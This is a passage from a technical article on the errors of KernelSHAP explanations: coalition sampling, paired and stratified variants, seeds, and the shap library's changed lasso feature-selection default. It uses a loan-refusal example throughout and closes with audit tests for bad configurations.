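|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2,046 | 2,070 | 100% | all | 100% |
| 14 | 16,382 | 2,076 | 12.7% | 1, 2, 12, 13 | 52% |
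| 20 | 1,048,574 | 2,088 | 0.2% | 1, 2, 18, 19 | 45% |
| 30 | 1,073,741,822 | 2,108 | 0.0002% | 1, 29 | 26% |

With up to 11 features, the default covers every coalition, so there is no sampling error. With more features, the share of coalitions covered falls sharply, but the share of weight covered falls much more slowly because the regression gives most weight to the small and large coalitions. Actual coverage can be slightly lower than the table shows. Olsen and Jullum found that the library stops sampling once its random draws, including repeats, reach four times the number of coalitions left in the budget.

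By the same arithmetic, the default completes size 3 for up to 13 features, size 2 for up to 21 and size 1 for up to 209. Completing size 1 requires a budget of at least

2(d − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(d − 1))

With 210 features, KernelSHAP needs 2,476 coalitions to guarantee that it tests each feature alone and removes each one alone from the full input. The default is 2,468, so with 210 or more features the library may skip some of these tests. A user could fix this at 210 features by adding eight coalitions, but 1,000 features need about 15,000 and the default provides only 4,048.

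Those 4,048 coalitions form about 2,024 complementary pairs, from which the regression must estimate 999 unknowns. That is only about two pairs per unknown with 1,000 features, compared with about 80 with 14 features. The regression probably still has a unique solution, but there are few extra pairs to average out the noise.

How much error the missing coalitions cause depends on how strongly the features interact. If the coalition values are additive, meaning that each feature has the same effect in every coalition, even a small sample gives the exact scores, as long as it has full rank.

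### The size of the random error

For independent draws, Mayer and Wüthrich prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as Covert and Lee had conjectured. They also derive its size. For large n, the covariance matrix of the scores is approximately

(1/n) · J⁻¹ · I · J⁻¹

J is the average of xxᵀ over the random coalitions, where x is a coalition's row in the regression after the constraint has eliminated one feature. I is the same average with each term multiplied by the linear model's squared residual for that coalition. If the linear model fits every coalition exactly, I and the sampling error are both zero.

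The loan model has misses of 0.2 for four of its six coalitions. The formula gives a standard error of 0.26/√n for short employment and the postcode flag, and 0.16/√n for existing debt. After 100 independent draws, the standard error of the flag's score is still 0.026, or 13% of the score. This may seem odd, because 100 draws almost certainly include all six coalitions. But some coalitions turn up more often than others, and the regression counts every draw. (The shap library avoids this here by evaluating each of the six once.)

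Mayer and Wüthrich tested the formula on a four-feature example, with 1,000 repetitions at each sample size, and it was already accurate at 256 draws. Both matrices can be estimated from the sample, so a single run is enough to calculate a margin of error. The formula doesn't apply directly to the shap library, which includes every coalition of some sizes and draws others at random.

Covert and Lee had earlier proposed a way to estimate the variance without such a formula. While the program collects n coalitions, it also computes a set of scores from each smaller batch of m coalitions. It measures the variance of the scores across batches and multiplies it by m/n. If the scores from batches of 100 have a standard deviation of 0.06, the standard deviation for 1,000 coalitions is about 0.019.

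They use this estimate to stop sampling once the largest standard deviation of any score is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Because the variance falls as 1/n, the program can also forecast how many coalitions it will need. If the ratio is 4% after 1,000 coalitions, reaching 1% takes about 16,000. In their tests, the forecasts started too high and became more accurate as the sample grew.

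This rule works better for a chart with one or two dominant features than for a refusal letter. Our applicant's three exact scores are equal, so with independent draws the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks as fast as the error, and the program would probably never reach the 1% threshold. When the gap is 0.5, the rule accepts a standard deviation of 0.005, which is too large to rank two features whose scores differ by 0.003. If the decision depends on the main reason, the relevant standard deviation is that of the difference between the top two scores.

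Covert and Lee derived a provably unbiased version of KernelSHAP, which replaces a matrix estimated from the sampled coalitions with its exact expected value. On four datasets, it needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy.

### Drawing a coalition together with its complement

Covert and Lee's most successful change was paired sampling, which also evaluates the complement of each coalition drawn. On the same four datasets, this reduced the number of samples required by a factor of nine on average, ranging from 2.5 for a breast-cancer model to 14 for German Credit. The shap library also pairs its random draws, but Olsen and Jullum found that when the number of features is even, version 0.46.0 doesn't pair the coalitions that contain exactly half of them. They couldn't tell whether this was deliberate.

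Pairing helps a lot even though the complement adds no independent equation. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why by splitting the coalition values into an odd part, which depends on the difference between a coalition's value and its complement's, and an even part, which depends on their sum. Shapley values depend only on the odd part.

In the loan model, {A} has the value 0.1 and {B, C} has 0.3, a difference of −0.2. The differences between {B} and {A, C} and between {C} and {A, B} are also −0.2. A linear model that gives each feature a score of 0.2 reproduces all three differences. Its errors of 0.2 for individual coalitions affect only the sum of each pair's values, not the difference. These errors cancel out when the sample includes both coalitions in a pair, but they distort the scores when it includes only one.

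Two pairs are therefore enough to explain the loan applicant correctly. {A} and {B, C} give a = 0.2, {B} and {A, C} give b = 0.2, and the constraint gives c = 0.2. More generally, Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if no interaction involves more than two features, any d − 1 independent coalitions and their complements produce the exact Shapley values for d features. For 20 features, that is 38 coalitions out of more than a million.

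With interactions of three or more features, pairing reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. Mayer and Wüthrich's proof of this reduction compares n pairs with n single coalitions, so the paired version gets twice as many model evaluations. A fair comparison would give both versions the same number. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that pairing isn't certain to do better under that condition, because it halves the number of independent rows. In their experiments with 10,000 evaluations, however, the paired versions of their method outperformed the unpaired ones on every dataset.

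With paired KernelSHAP, interactions among some features can also distort the scores of others. Mayer and Wüthrich built an example with five features. The first two interact only with each other, while the other three interact in a more complicated way. After 100 random pairs, KernelSHAP gave the first feature −0.859 instead of −0.815. PermutationSHAP switches the features one at a time in a random order and then in the reverse order. One order and its reverse gave exact scores for the first two features, but the scores for the other three were far off, for instance 1.48 instead of 0.60.

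Neither method is better for every purpose. In a ten-feature example, PermutationSHAP was more accurate for the same number of samples, but each of its samples takes 20 evaluations, compared with two for a KernelSHAP pair. KernelSHAP was more accurate for the same number of evaluations. PermutationSHAP has an important advantage when an auditor wants to know whether a model uses the postcode at all. Switching an unused feature never changes the output, so its score is exactly zero however few orders the program tries.

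### Completing one size at a time

Kelodjou and colleagues reduce the randomness itself with a method called ST-SHAP. It evaluates every coalition in a pair of sizes if the budget covers them all, then draws any remaining coalitions at random from the next pair only. In the example with 15 features and a budget of 1,200, it evaluates all 910 coalitions of sizes 3 and 12 and draws the last 50 from sizes 4 and 11. With a budget of 30, 240 or 1,150, ST-SHAP makes no random draws because the budget exactly covers complete pairs.

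The experiments comparing KernelSHAP with ST-SHAP covered ten predictions from each of eight datasets. Each explanation was repeated 20 times and limited to four features. Stability was the number of features common to all 20 explanations divided by the number that appeared in any of them. For one prediction from a dataset of dry beans, ordinary KernelSHAP reached 0.74 with a budget of 200 coalitions. ST-SHAP reached 1.0 whenever the budget was exactly enough to include every coalition up to a given size, which follows from its design, and it was generally more stable than KernelSHAP at other budgets. The four-feature limit probably exaggerates the instability of both methods, since a tiny change can push a feature into or out of the explanation.

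Scores that are identical in every run can still be wrong. Suppose the lender uses the formula 0.1 + 0.6·A·B·C and the record also contains an unused column D. Against an all-zero row, our applicant's exact scores are 0.2 each for A, B and C, and zero for D. If KernelSHAP uses only the eight coalitions of sizes 1 and 3, it gives 0.225 each for A, B and C, and −0.075 for D. It would repeat these scores in every run with those coalitions, each time falsely suggesting that D helped the applicant.

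Kelodjou and colleagues tested how close the scores from the first sizes alone come to the exact Shapley values. They report the rank correlation between the two sets of scores and R², which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if the estimates are no better than giving every feature the same score. These are some of the averages:

| Dataset and model | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, random forest | 0.91 | 0.99 |
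| Adult income, neural network | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Credit card default, random forest | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Dry beans, support vector machine | 0.86 | −0.07 |

Kelodjou and colleagues consider the rankings almost the same and recommend these scores for large datasets. That judgment is fair for the house prices but not for the credit card model, although the credit card average comes from only ten predictions. They also report that ST-SHAP's linear model matches the black box about as well as KernelSHAP's does. This is weak evidence because they checked the match on the same coalitions used for fitting, where a good fit mainly indicates that those coalitions involve little interaction.

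Completing more coalition sizes brings the scores closer to the exact values, but stopping early leaves out the middle sizes. With 15 features and 1,200 coalitions, ST-SHAP never evaluates sizes 5 to 10, which carry 26% of the regression weight. Olsen and Jullum tried a similar rule, which completes a size as soon as the budget allows. The rule did well when the budget left nothing to sample, but they rejected it because its results were too erratic at other budgets.

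### Replacing the random weights

Olsen and Jullum's own improvement keeps the random draws but changes how the regression weights them. KernelSHAP normally weights a sampled coalition by how often it was drawn, which adds noise unrelated to the model. Replacing these counts with the ordinary kernel weights works badly unless the sample includes nearly all coalitions. There are so many middle-sized coalitions that most are missing from the sample, and the few that are included would carry too little weight to represent the rest.

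The corrected weight is proportional to the number of times a coalition should come up, given that it comes up at all. For L independent draws with probability p for the coalition, this gives

w ∝ p / (1 − (1 − p)^L)

For pairs, the formula uses 2p and L/2. A coalition that the program was almost sure to draw keeps its kernel weight, while an unlikely one gets a larger weight to account for similar coalitions that the sample missed. For the loan applicant, all six coalitions get equal weights, so once each has been drawn, the scores are exactly 0.2 and the standard error falls from 0.026 to zero.

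Olsen and Jullum combined these weights with the shap library's complete sizes and paired all the random draws. The combination needed 5% to 50% fewer coalitions than the library's method to reach the same average error, depending on the budget and the correlation between features. They tested it on simulated data with 10 and 20 features and on a wine-quality dataset with 11. The error fell abruptly whenever the budget became large enough to complete another size. With ten features, this happened at 268 coalitions, so a budget of 270 is a much better choice than one of 260.

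Their experiments used conditional Shapley values, though they say the method works equally well for KernelSHAP's usual marginal values. The two can require very different numbers of coalitions. For a linear model with 20 correlated features, they needed between 2,000 and 300,000 coalitions to reduce the average error to about 1% of the average score. With marginal replacement, a linear model has additive coalition values, so 19 independent coalitions would give the exact answer. A user who switches to conditional scores and keeps the default of 2,088 coalitions may therefore introduce substantial sampling error where there was none.

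### Leverage scores and OddSHAP

LeverageSHAP, which Musco and Witter published in 2025, replaces KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities with ones based on leverage, a measure of how strongly a coalition's value can influence the fitted scores. In this regression, the total leverage is the same for every coalition size, so the method draws each size with equal probability and then picks a coalition of that size at random. KernelSHAP draws the smallest and largest sizes more often. With 30 features, 26% of its purely random draws have size 1 or 29, and many of these are repeats because there are only 60 such coalitions. LeverageSHAP uses 7% of its draws on those sizes, which leaves more for the sizes in between. It also has to adjust the regression weights for the new probabilities.

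Fumagalli and colleagues compared LeverageSHAP, which they describe as an improved variant of KernelSHAP, with sampling random orders of the features. With about 100 evaluations per feature, LeverageSHAP's mean squared error was 3 to 16 times smaller on all eight models. Their benchmark has no separate result for the original KernelSHAP, so it doesn't show how much a user of the shap library would gain by switching to LeverageSHAP.

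Their own method, OddSHAP, also adds interactions to the regression. It samples coalitions in pairs and fits a model made of many small decision trees to their values. It uses this model to pick the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features, such as three or five, then repeats the regression with these included. In the modified loan formula with the term 0.6·A·B·C, such an interaction causes all the error in the scores from the eight small and large coalitions. Adding a term for this interaction to the regression stops it from distorting the scores of single features.

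With 10,000 evaluations, OddSHAP's mean squared error was 6 to 62 times smaller than LeverageSHAP's, except on a house-price model, where the improvement was too large to show on the same chart. The gains depend on the model. With about 100 evaluations per feature, the error for a language model that classifies film reviews fell by a factor of only 1.7.

OddSHAP needs at least ten evaluations per feature to work as intended. With fewer, it returns the Shapley values of its decision trees, which are not guaranteed to converge to those of the original model. Its running time also grows with the cube of the number of evaluations. On several tree-based models, a competing method that uses a fixed list of coalitions did better. That method assumes that no interaction involves five or more features, which seems to hold for those models but fails for neural networks.

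### Why a seed may not fix the coalitions

Setting a random seed often fails to make a program draw the same coalitions in every run. Captum's KernelSHAP function has no seed argument and uses PyTorch's global random number generator, which other parts of the program can also use. If an auditor sets the seed once and explains applicants 1 to 17 in turn, the coalitions for applicant 17 depend on how many random numbers the earlier explanations used. Explaining applicant 17 alone with the same seed gives different coalitions and different scores. To avoid this, the auditor has to set the seed again immediately before each explanation.

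Some programs accept a seed that has no effect, as happened in the experiments by Hwang and colleagues. A working seed fixes only the random numbers, so the coalitions can still change if the library version or the budget changes, or if one more feature matches the background and drops out of the regression.

A program can avoid the problem by drawing one list of coalitions and using it for everyone. Olsen and Jullum note that the matrix for turning coalition values into scores depends only on the list, so the program can compute it once and apply it to every prediction. This saves time and makes the explanations repeatable, but it gives them all the same flaws. If the list is {B} and {C}, every applicant with all three marks gets a postcode score of zero against the all-zero row, so comparing their explanations would make the zero look well supported.

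Someone can also choose a seed that gives a convenient result. A lender that explains each refusal with two random coalitions could rerun the program with different seeds until the postcode scores zero. Five of the 12 choices that determine the scores give (0.4, 0.2, 0), so the lender would probably need only a few attempts. Anyone who repeated the run with the recorded seed would get the same zero.

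## Regularisation that sets feature scores to zero

The shap library can give a score of exactly zero to a feature that the model uses, even if the background suits the question and it evaluates every coalition. By default, the library keeps at most ten features in each explanation and sets the others to zero, so this can happen in any model with more than ten features.

### Selecting features, then fitting again

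The selection step adds a penalty to the regression. In its simplest form, it minimises

½ · Σ over S of w(S) · ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ over i in S of βᵢ )² + λ · ( |β₁| + … + |β_d| )

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the lasso, whose L1 penalty produces exact zeros. Take a single coefficient whose best value without a penalty is z. The quantity to minimise is then ½(β − z)² + λ|β|, and the minimum is at zero whenever z lies between −λ and λ. Otherwise it is λ closer to zero than z.

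The penalty also shrinks the nonzero coefficients, so the library doesn't report them. Instead, it fits the regression again without a penalty, using only the features with nonzero coefficients. This second fit undoes the shrinkage, which is why the SHAP documentation describes the procedure as based on a "debiased lasso". But the second fit must satisfy additivity, so it divides the whole difference between the prediction and the base value among the kept features, including the dropped features' share.

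When all coalitions take part, there is a simple formula for what each kept feature gains. The kernel weights treat all features alike. Among scores with the correct sum, the regression's weighted error therefore equals a constant plus a fixed multiple of Σ(βᵢ − φᵢ)², where φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i. The second fit returns the scores closest to the Shapley values that have the correct sum and are zero for the dropped features. These are

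βᵢ = φᵢ + R/m

where R is the sum of the dropped features' Shapley values and m is the number of features kept.

Suppose the lender explains our applicant's refusal against a background in which half the rows have the postcode flag and none has short employment or existing debt. The exact scores are 0.3 for short employment, 0.2 for existing debt and 0.1 for the flag. The lender wants only two reasons in each refusal letter, so it sets the library to keep two features. The L1 fit drops the flag, and the second fit splits the flag's 0.1 equally between the other two features, giving scores of (0.35, 0.25, 0), which still sum to 0.6.

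Selection distorts the scores more when many features contribute equally. For example, suppose a model adds 0.05 to its output for each of 20 yes-or-no features. The applicant has all 20 and the background row has none, so the prediction is 1, the base value is 0 and every Shapley value is 0.05. If the library keeps ten features and uses all coalitions, each kept feature gets 0.1 and the other ten get zero. Additivity holds, but every score is wrong. All 184,756 ways to choose ten features out of 20 fit equally well, so the choice depends on something unrelated to the model, such as column order or rounding error.

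The result is slightly worse with the default budget, because the program samples only about 2,000 of the million coalitions. That sample would give exact scores without selection, since the model has no interactions. After selection, the ten dropped features still change the coalition values, but the regression has no coefficients for them. Their effects act as noise in the fit, so the kept scores scatter around 0.1.

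### What each option keeps

The l1_reg parameter controls the selection. *Compare the three regularization choices in original repo*, a task in Red Hat's issue tracker, lists three algorithms in the shap code: LARS path, LassoLarsIC and Lasso. The task is to determine when each one is suitable, but it doesn't include an answer.

With num_features(k), the user sets the number of features to keep. Least angle regression (LARS) starts with a penalty so strong that every coefficient is zero, then relaxes it so that features enter one at a time. It presumably stops once k features have entered.

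L1 regularisation can drop a feature with a larger effect than one it keeps. Suppose a model adds up the separate effects of 11 features. Nine raise an applicant's refusal score by 0.06 each, one raises it by 0.02, and one lowers it by 0.03. If the explanation can include only ten features, the L1 fit drops the one with −0.03 and keeps the one with 0.02. While the penalty keeps the coefficients small, the fitted outputs are too low, so adding any feature that raises the output improves the fit. A feature that lowers the output improves the fit only when the other coefficients have nearly reached their full size. For a refused applicant, selection therefore tends to keep features that raised the refusal score over those that lowered it. If the model lowers the refusal score of married applicants by 0.03, a refused married applicant's explanation may not show it.

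The options "aic" and "bic" let a formula choose the number of features. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria both weigh the error of a fit against its size. In their usual form, with n coalitions, m features and a sum of squared errors RSS, they are

AIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + 2m and BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + m · ln(n)

and the program picks the set of features with the lowest value. With 2,088 coalitions, AIC accepts another feature if it reduces the squared error by more than about 0.1%, while BIC requires about 0.4%. In the 20-feature example, either criterion should keep all 20, because dropping even one leaves an error that the others can't remove.

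Both criteria assume the remaining error is random noise, but in KernelSHAP much of it comes from interactions between features. Because the threshold is a percentage of that error, a weak feature is more likely to get a score of zero if other features interact strongly.

A user can also pass a number, which the library uses as alpha, the penalty strength in the Lasso class of the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The right number depends on the units of the output. If the lender expresses refusal scores as percentages instead of fractions, every coefficient becomes 100 times larger, and the same penalty has a hundredth of its former effect. A penalty that works for house prices in dollars could therefore remove every feature from a model that outputs probabilities.

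For the loan applicant and the all-zero background row, an L1 fit with a numeric penalty keeps either all three features or none, because the features have equal Shapley values and equal support in the regression. If it keeps all three, the second fit returns the exact scores of 0.2 each.

The SHAP documentation doesn't specify what the library returns if no feature survives. It appears to return zero for every feature, which would break additivity, since the applicant's scores should sum to 0.6. Patel warns that selection can break additivity. An empty selection is the most likely cause, because the second fit restores the correct sum if at least one feature remains. According to the SHAP release notes, version 0.52.0 fixed a division by zero in heatmap charts when all scores are zero. So all-zero explanations do reach users, although a background identical to the instance also produces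 them. A user can check what the installed version returns by explaining a small model with a very large penalty.

To switch selection off, the user sets l1_reg to 0 or False, as Seldon's manual explains.

For a model with several outputs, the library seems to select features separately for each output, since its solve method takes the output's index as an argument. If the outputs are the probabilities of three classes, a feature's exact scores for them sum to zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1. Separate selection can break this relation, so that a feature gets zero for one class and a positive score for another, with no negative score to balance it.

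### How the default changed

The library's older default, "auto", chose features by AIC, but only when the program had evaluated less than 20% of all coalitions. Version 0.28.0 deprecated this setting, with num_features(10) planned as its eventual replacement. A tutorial by Contextual AI, another explanation toolkit, still shows the library's warning from that time, with the change scheduled for version 0.29.

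The default changed in version 0.47.0, released on 5 March 2025. The documentation of the shap_values method records the change in one line. The release notes for that version mention speed improvements and a bug fix for KernelExplainer, but not the new default. The only breaking change they list concerns an old type of bar chart.

The table compares the two rules at the default coalition budget. It counts only features that differ from the background in at least one row.

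| Varying features | Share of coalitions covered, at most | "auto" | num_features(10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | keeps all | keeps all |
| 11 | 100% | keeps all | drops 1 |
| 12 | 51% | keeps all | drops 2 |
| 13 | 25% | keeps all | drops 3 |
| 14 | 13% | AIC decides | drops 4 |
| 20 | 0.2% | AIC decides | drops 10 |

With 11 features, the default budget covers every coalition. The older default regularisation then returned the exact Shapley values, but the new one sets one feature's score to zero. If that feature's Shapley value was 0.04, it loses the full 0.04, while each of the other ten gains only 0.004.

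A lender whose model uses 13 features would find at least three zero scores in every explanation after upgrading from version 0.46 to 0.47, even though neither the model nor the lender's own code had changed. An auditor comparing explanations from before and after the upgrade might conclude that the lender had stopped using the features that scored zero.

The old rule was also flawed, because the coalition budget could switch the selection on or off. With 14 features, a budget of 3,200 coalitions covers slightly less than 20% of them, and one of 3,300 slightly more. A user who added those 100 coalitions to reduce the sampling error could also turn several zeros into nonzero scores. Under num_features(10), the number of features selected doesn't depend on the budget.

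### Defaults in other libraries

Programs that offer KernelSHAP under another name don't all follow the shap library's current default:

| Software | Default | With 12 varying features |
|---|---|---|
| shap 0.46 | "auto" | keeps all at the default budget |
| shap 0.47.0 and later | num_features(10) | drops 2 |
| Alibi | the installed shap version's default | keeps all or drops 2 |
| H2O Sonar | "auto" | depends on the budget |
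| cuML | "auto" | not documented |

The manual for Alibi, Seldon's explanation library, gives the l1_reg default as "auto", with the 20% rule. But Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers* shows that Alibi passes the user's options to shap without setting l1_reg itself, so with shap 0.47.0 or later, users who rely on the default get num_features(10) instead. The metadata attached to an explanation doesn't show which rule applied, because it covers the grouping and background options but not l1_reg. A comment in the code does warn that feature selection changes the scores of the remaining features.

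Alibi can also add up the scores of the columns that represent one categorical feature, such as occupation. If the user doesn't switch selection off, most of the scores it adds may be zero. Patel's income model, for example, turns 12 features into 106 columns, 15 of them for occupation. Explaining the columns directly with num_features(10) would give at most ten of the 106 a nonzero score. Alibi's option to group a categorical feature's columns avoids this.

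*Original Feature Importance Explainer (Kernel SHAP) Demo* shows that H2O Sonar, another library for explaining models, still uses "auto" while describing it as deprecated. The library also leaves the coalition budget empty by default and determines it at run time. An auditor therefore can't tell from the saved parameters whether the program evaluated more or less than 20% of the coalitions, or whether it selected features as a result.

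cuML, a library from the RAPIDS project that runs on graphics processors, has its own version of the method, based on shap's. RAPIDS's *KernelExplainer* lists "auto" as the default without explaining what it does. Two people who explain the same 12-feature model with default settings, one in shap and one in cuML, may therefore get different numbers of zeros.

### A study that switched selection off

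Patel set the penalty to zero in an experiment that measured small changes in scores. He trained a random forest to predict income from the Adult census data and then kept it fixed. He replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age bin before passing their data to the model. He used three, five or ten bins, either of equal width or with boundaries at quantiles of age, which made six versions. In each version, he explained the predictions for the same 120 people with three different seeds, using 12 features, 40 background rows and 1,500 coalitions.

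Repeating KernelSHAP with a different seed on the original ages typically changed age's score by 0.0003. Binning the ages changed it by 2.4 to 59 times as much, depending on the bins. Binning changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people, and the order of the features stayed almost the same, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.979. Binning would therefore be hard to notice from the order of the features alone, but it could change a reader's conclusion about how much age mattered if they compared the sizes of the scores.

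Patel proves that binning age gives the same KernelSHAP scores as leaving the model unchanged and replacing the ages of the explained person and the background people with their binned values. Binning can therefore create zeros of the kind described in "Background data that hides a feature's effect". With three equal-width bins, everyone under about 41 gets the age 29.2, so age contributes nothing when KernelSHAP compares two such people.

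Patel gives three reasons for switching selection off. Exact zeros would create ties in every measure of rank, they could break additivity, and 1,500 coalitions are enough to determine the scores of 12 features without selection. The current default would have set at least two of the 12 features to zero in each explanation. If their Shapley values added up to 0.003, each kept score would have risen by about 0.0003, as much as the typical difference between seeds. If selection had dropped age after binning, the measured change would have been age's whole score.

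He describes the library's default as selection by AIC, which matches "auto", not num_features(10). But he used version 0.54.1, which came well after the documented change. His precaution mattered because of the newer default, which he doesn't mention. Under the old rule it would have made no difference, because 1,500 coalitions are about 37% of the total and "auto" would have skipped the selection. If someone who documents his settings this carefully can miss the change, ordinary users probably miss it too.

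Patel never ran the experiment with feature selection switched on, so it doesn't measure how much harm selection does. His explanations satisfied additivity to within 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but as he says, this holds by construction. Explanations limited to ten features would have passed the same check.

### When selection helps

People can't take in 100 scores at once, and a refusal letter has room for only a few reasons. A program can shorten the explanation without a second fit by calculating all the scores, showing the largest and adding up the rest. The shap library's beeswarm chart has an entry for the sum of the other features, which version 0.47.0 made optional. For the model with 20 equal features, such a chart would show ten scores of 0.05 and a remainder of 0.5. This is about as short as the explanation with ten scores of 0.1, and all its numbers are correct.

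The better argument for selection is that it can give the regression a unique solution when there are few coalitions. With 200 features and 100 coalitions, an ordinary regression has 199 unknowns and no unique solution. If selection keeps ten features, the regression has nine unknowns and normally has a unique solution. If the model uses only a few of its 200 inputs, the L1 fit has a good chance of finding them, and the unused inputs then correctly get zero instead of a score caused by sampling noise.

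However, a unique solution can still be wrong. If the tenth and eleventh features have similar effects, which one is kept depends on the sampled coalitions, so one run may give a feature 0.06 and the next may give it zero. The advantage also depends on the model using few features, and an auditor of a black box usually doesn't know in advance whether it does.

This argument supports some selection at low coverage, as under "auto", but even that old rule started selecting features earlier than necessary. With 14 features, the regression has 13 unknowns and more than 2,000 coalitions to estimate them from. The argument doesn't support the new rule at 11 features, because the program already has every coalition and selection can only make the scores less accurate.

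### Averages and claims of no effect

Both Alibi and H2O Sonar measure a feature's overall importance by its average absolute score over many predictions. Averaging reduces sampling noise, but each score that the selection step sets to zero still lowers the average.

Suppose a protected feature such as age has a Shapley value of 0.2 for 5% of applicants and 0.03 for the rest. Its true average is 0.0385. If age is among the ten selected features only for the 5%, its reported average is about 0.01, roughly a quarter of the true value. If age had a Shapley value of 0.03 for everyone and were never selected, its reported average would be zero, regardless of the number of applicants.

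The H2O Sonar demonstration shows which features are most at risk of being set to zero. It ranks 22 features of a credit card default model by their average absolute scores. The latest repayment status ranks first at 0.592, age 16th at 0.011, and marital status 17th at 0.009. The run used "auto", and shap's default budget would cover only 0.05% of the coalitions for 22 features, so these averages may already include zeros from selection by AIC. If the features ranked in this order for every customer, num_features(10) would always set the scores for age and marital status to zero. The 12 lowest features together account for about 10% of the total importance, and KernelSHAP would reassign their contributions to the kept features.

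A lender whose model uses 30 features might say that sex scored zero in all 5,000 of its explanations. If the lender used the current default, this shows only that sex was never among the top ten features. The claim would be much stronger if the scores were still zero without the penalty.

An effect outside the top ten can also be harmful. Suppose the lender refuses everyone with a refusal score above 0.5, and being a woman adds 0.02 to the score regardless of the other inputs. A woman with a score of 0.51 would have been accepted if she were a man. Ten other features may well have affected her score more, in which case her explanation would show zero for sex.

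## Tests that reveal a bad configuration

Most of the tests below need the model, the background rows and the explainer's settings. An auditor who has only a finished chart can do little more than add up the scores.

### Additivity and the base value

The auditor runs the model on the explained instance and on every background row, then checks that the scores sum to the prediction minus the average background output. If that average differs from the explainer's expected value, the explainer used different background rows or weights than intended.

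A failed check points to a serious fault. The selection step may have dropped every feature, or the chart may combine the scores for one class with the prediction for another. The scores and the prediction may also be on different scales, as when the loan applicant's log-odds scores add up to 3.04 but the refusal score rises by only 0.6. Or the model may return different outputs for the same input, as a neural network can if it still applies the random dropout used in training.

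Most bad configurations pass a check that the attributions sum to the correct total. For the loan applicant, a background of flagged postcodes gives (0.4, 0.2, 0), and an unlucky pair of coalitions gives (0, 0.2, 0.4). Selecting two features against a background where half the postcodes are flagged gives (0.35, 0.25, 0). All three pass because their attributions sum to 0.6.

### Sorting the zeros

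Three steps separate the possible causes of an exact zero:

1. Count the zeros in each explanation, treating anything below about 10⁻¹⁰ as zero to allow for rounding. If 13 features vary and no explanation ever has more than ten nonzero scores, selection is almost certainly switched on.
2. Run the explainer again with l1_reg set to 0, keeping the background, budget and seed. If a score is now clearly different from zero, selection had removed it.
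3. For each remaining zero, calculate the share of background rows that have the instance's value of that feature. If the share is 100%, the score was bound to be zero.

In the half-flagged example, the second step changes the scores from (0.35, 0.25, 0) to the exact values, (0.3, 0.2, 0.1). When the reference row is (0, 0, 1), the second step doesn't change the scores, and the third step reveals the cause.

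The new score must exceed the usual difference between runs, because sampling noise can give an unused feature a small score once the penalty is off. The third step should use the rows stored in the explainer, because k-means may have removed a rare value. Shares just below 100% also matter because they can push a score close to zero.

A feature can pass all three steps and still be hidden if its effect depends on another feature that never varies, as happens with the postcode flag among long-employed people.

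### The rank of the regression

The evaluated coalitions may not determine a unique set of scores. To check, the auditor writes each coalition except the empty and full ones as a row of zeros and ones, subtracts the last column from each of the others, and then drops the last column. A program does the same subtraction when it uses additivity to eliminate the last score. For d features, the remaining d − 1 columns must have rank d − 1 for the scores to be unique.

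The coalitions {A} and {B, C} give the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Subtracting the last column from the other two leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which have rank 1 instead of 2, so the regression can't separate existing debt from the postcode flag. The coalitions {A} and {B} leave (1, 0) and (0, 1), which pass the test with rank 2, but the regression then gives the flag 0.4 instead of its exact value of 0.2.

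If the program doesn't report its coalitions, the auditor can wrap the model in a function that stores every row it receives. KernelSHAP sends one modified copy of the background for each coalition. A feature that varies between the instance and the background belongs to the coalition exactly when every row of that copy has the instance's value. If L1 selection has removed features, the check should cover only the columns that remain.

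The auditor can also count impossible inputs in the stored rows, such as a 35-year-old in the "older" life stage. This count requires a list of known rules and doesn't measure how much the impossible rows change the scores.

### Repeated runs and a doubled budget

Repeating an explanation with new seeds, while keeping the model, background and budget fixed, measures the random error from sampling coalitions. If the decision depends on the main reason, the auditor should count how often the leading feature changes. Five runs are a weak test because, if the leading feature changes in one run out of ten, all five will agree 59% of the time. The auditor needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change.

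If scores agree to the last digit, then probably either the program evaluated every coalition or the seed has no effect on the sampling. The number of coalitions shows which is more likely.

Doubling the budget can catch errors that repetition misses. With the lender's modified formula, 0.1 + 0.6·A·B·C, a program limited to the eight coalitions of sizes 1 and 3 always gives the unused column D a score of −0.075. Doubling the budget to 16 lets it evaluate all 14 coalitions between the empty and the full one, and D's score becomes zero. Selection should be off in both runs so that only the number of coalitions changes.

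Neither test catches an error that is present at full coverage, such as the false zero that the shap library's default selection produces with 11 varying features.

### Intervals from a single run

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesSHAP, an early way to estimate the error without repeating the run. BayesSHAP treats the differences between the linear model and the coalition values as normally distributed random noise. It combines this noise model with a prior distribution for the scores to produce a credible interval for each feature. If the assumptions hold, a 95% interval should contain the true score with 95% probability.

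One test checked how often intervals calculated from 100 coalitions contained the values estimated from 10,000. They did so 87.9% of the time for a model trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, and 89.6% for German Credit. For images, the figure ranged from 89.2% to 98.4%. The intervals for the two tabular datasets were therefore too narrow, missing the value at least twice as often as they should. The comparison values came from the same regression with more coalitions, so the test doesn't show whether the intervals contain the exact Shapley values.

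For the loan model, ordinary KernelSHAP with all six coalitions returns the exact scores, but its linear model still misses four coalition values by 0.2. BayesSHAP would treat these misses as noise and report uncertainty even though there is no sampling error. Its published formula also omits the additivity constraint and includes a prior that pulls every score towards zero. The formula gives each feature 0.075 instead of 0.2 when applied to the six loan coalitions, with values measured from the base value. The prior's effect fades as the sample grows.

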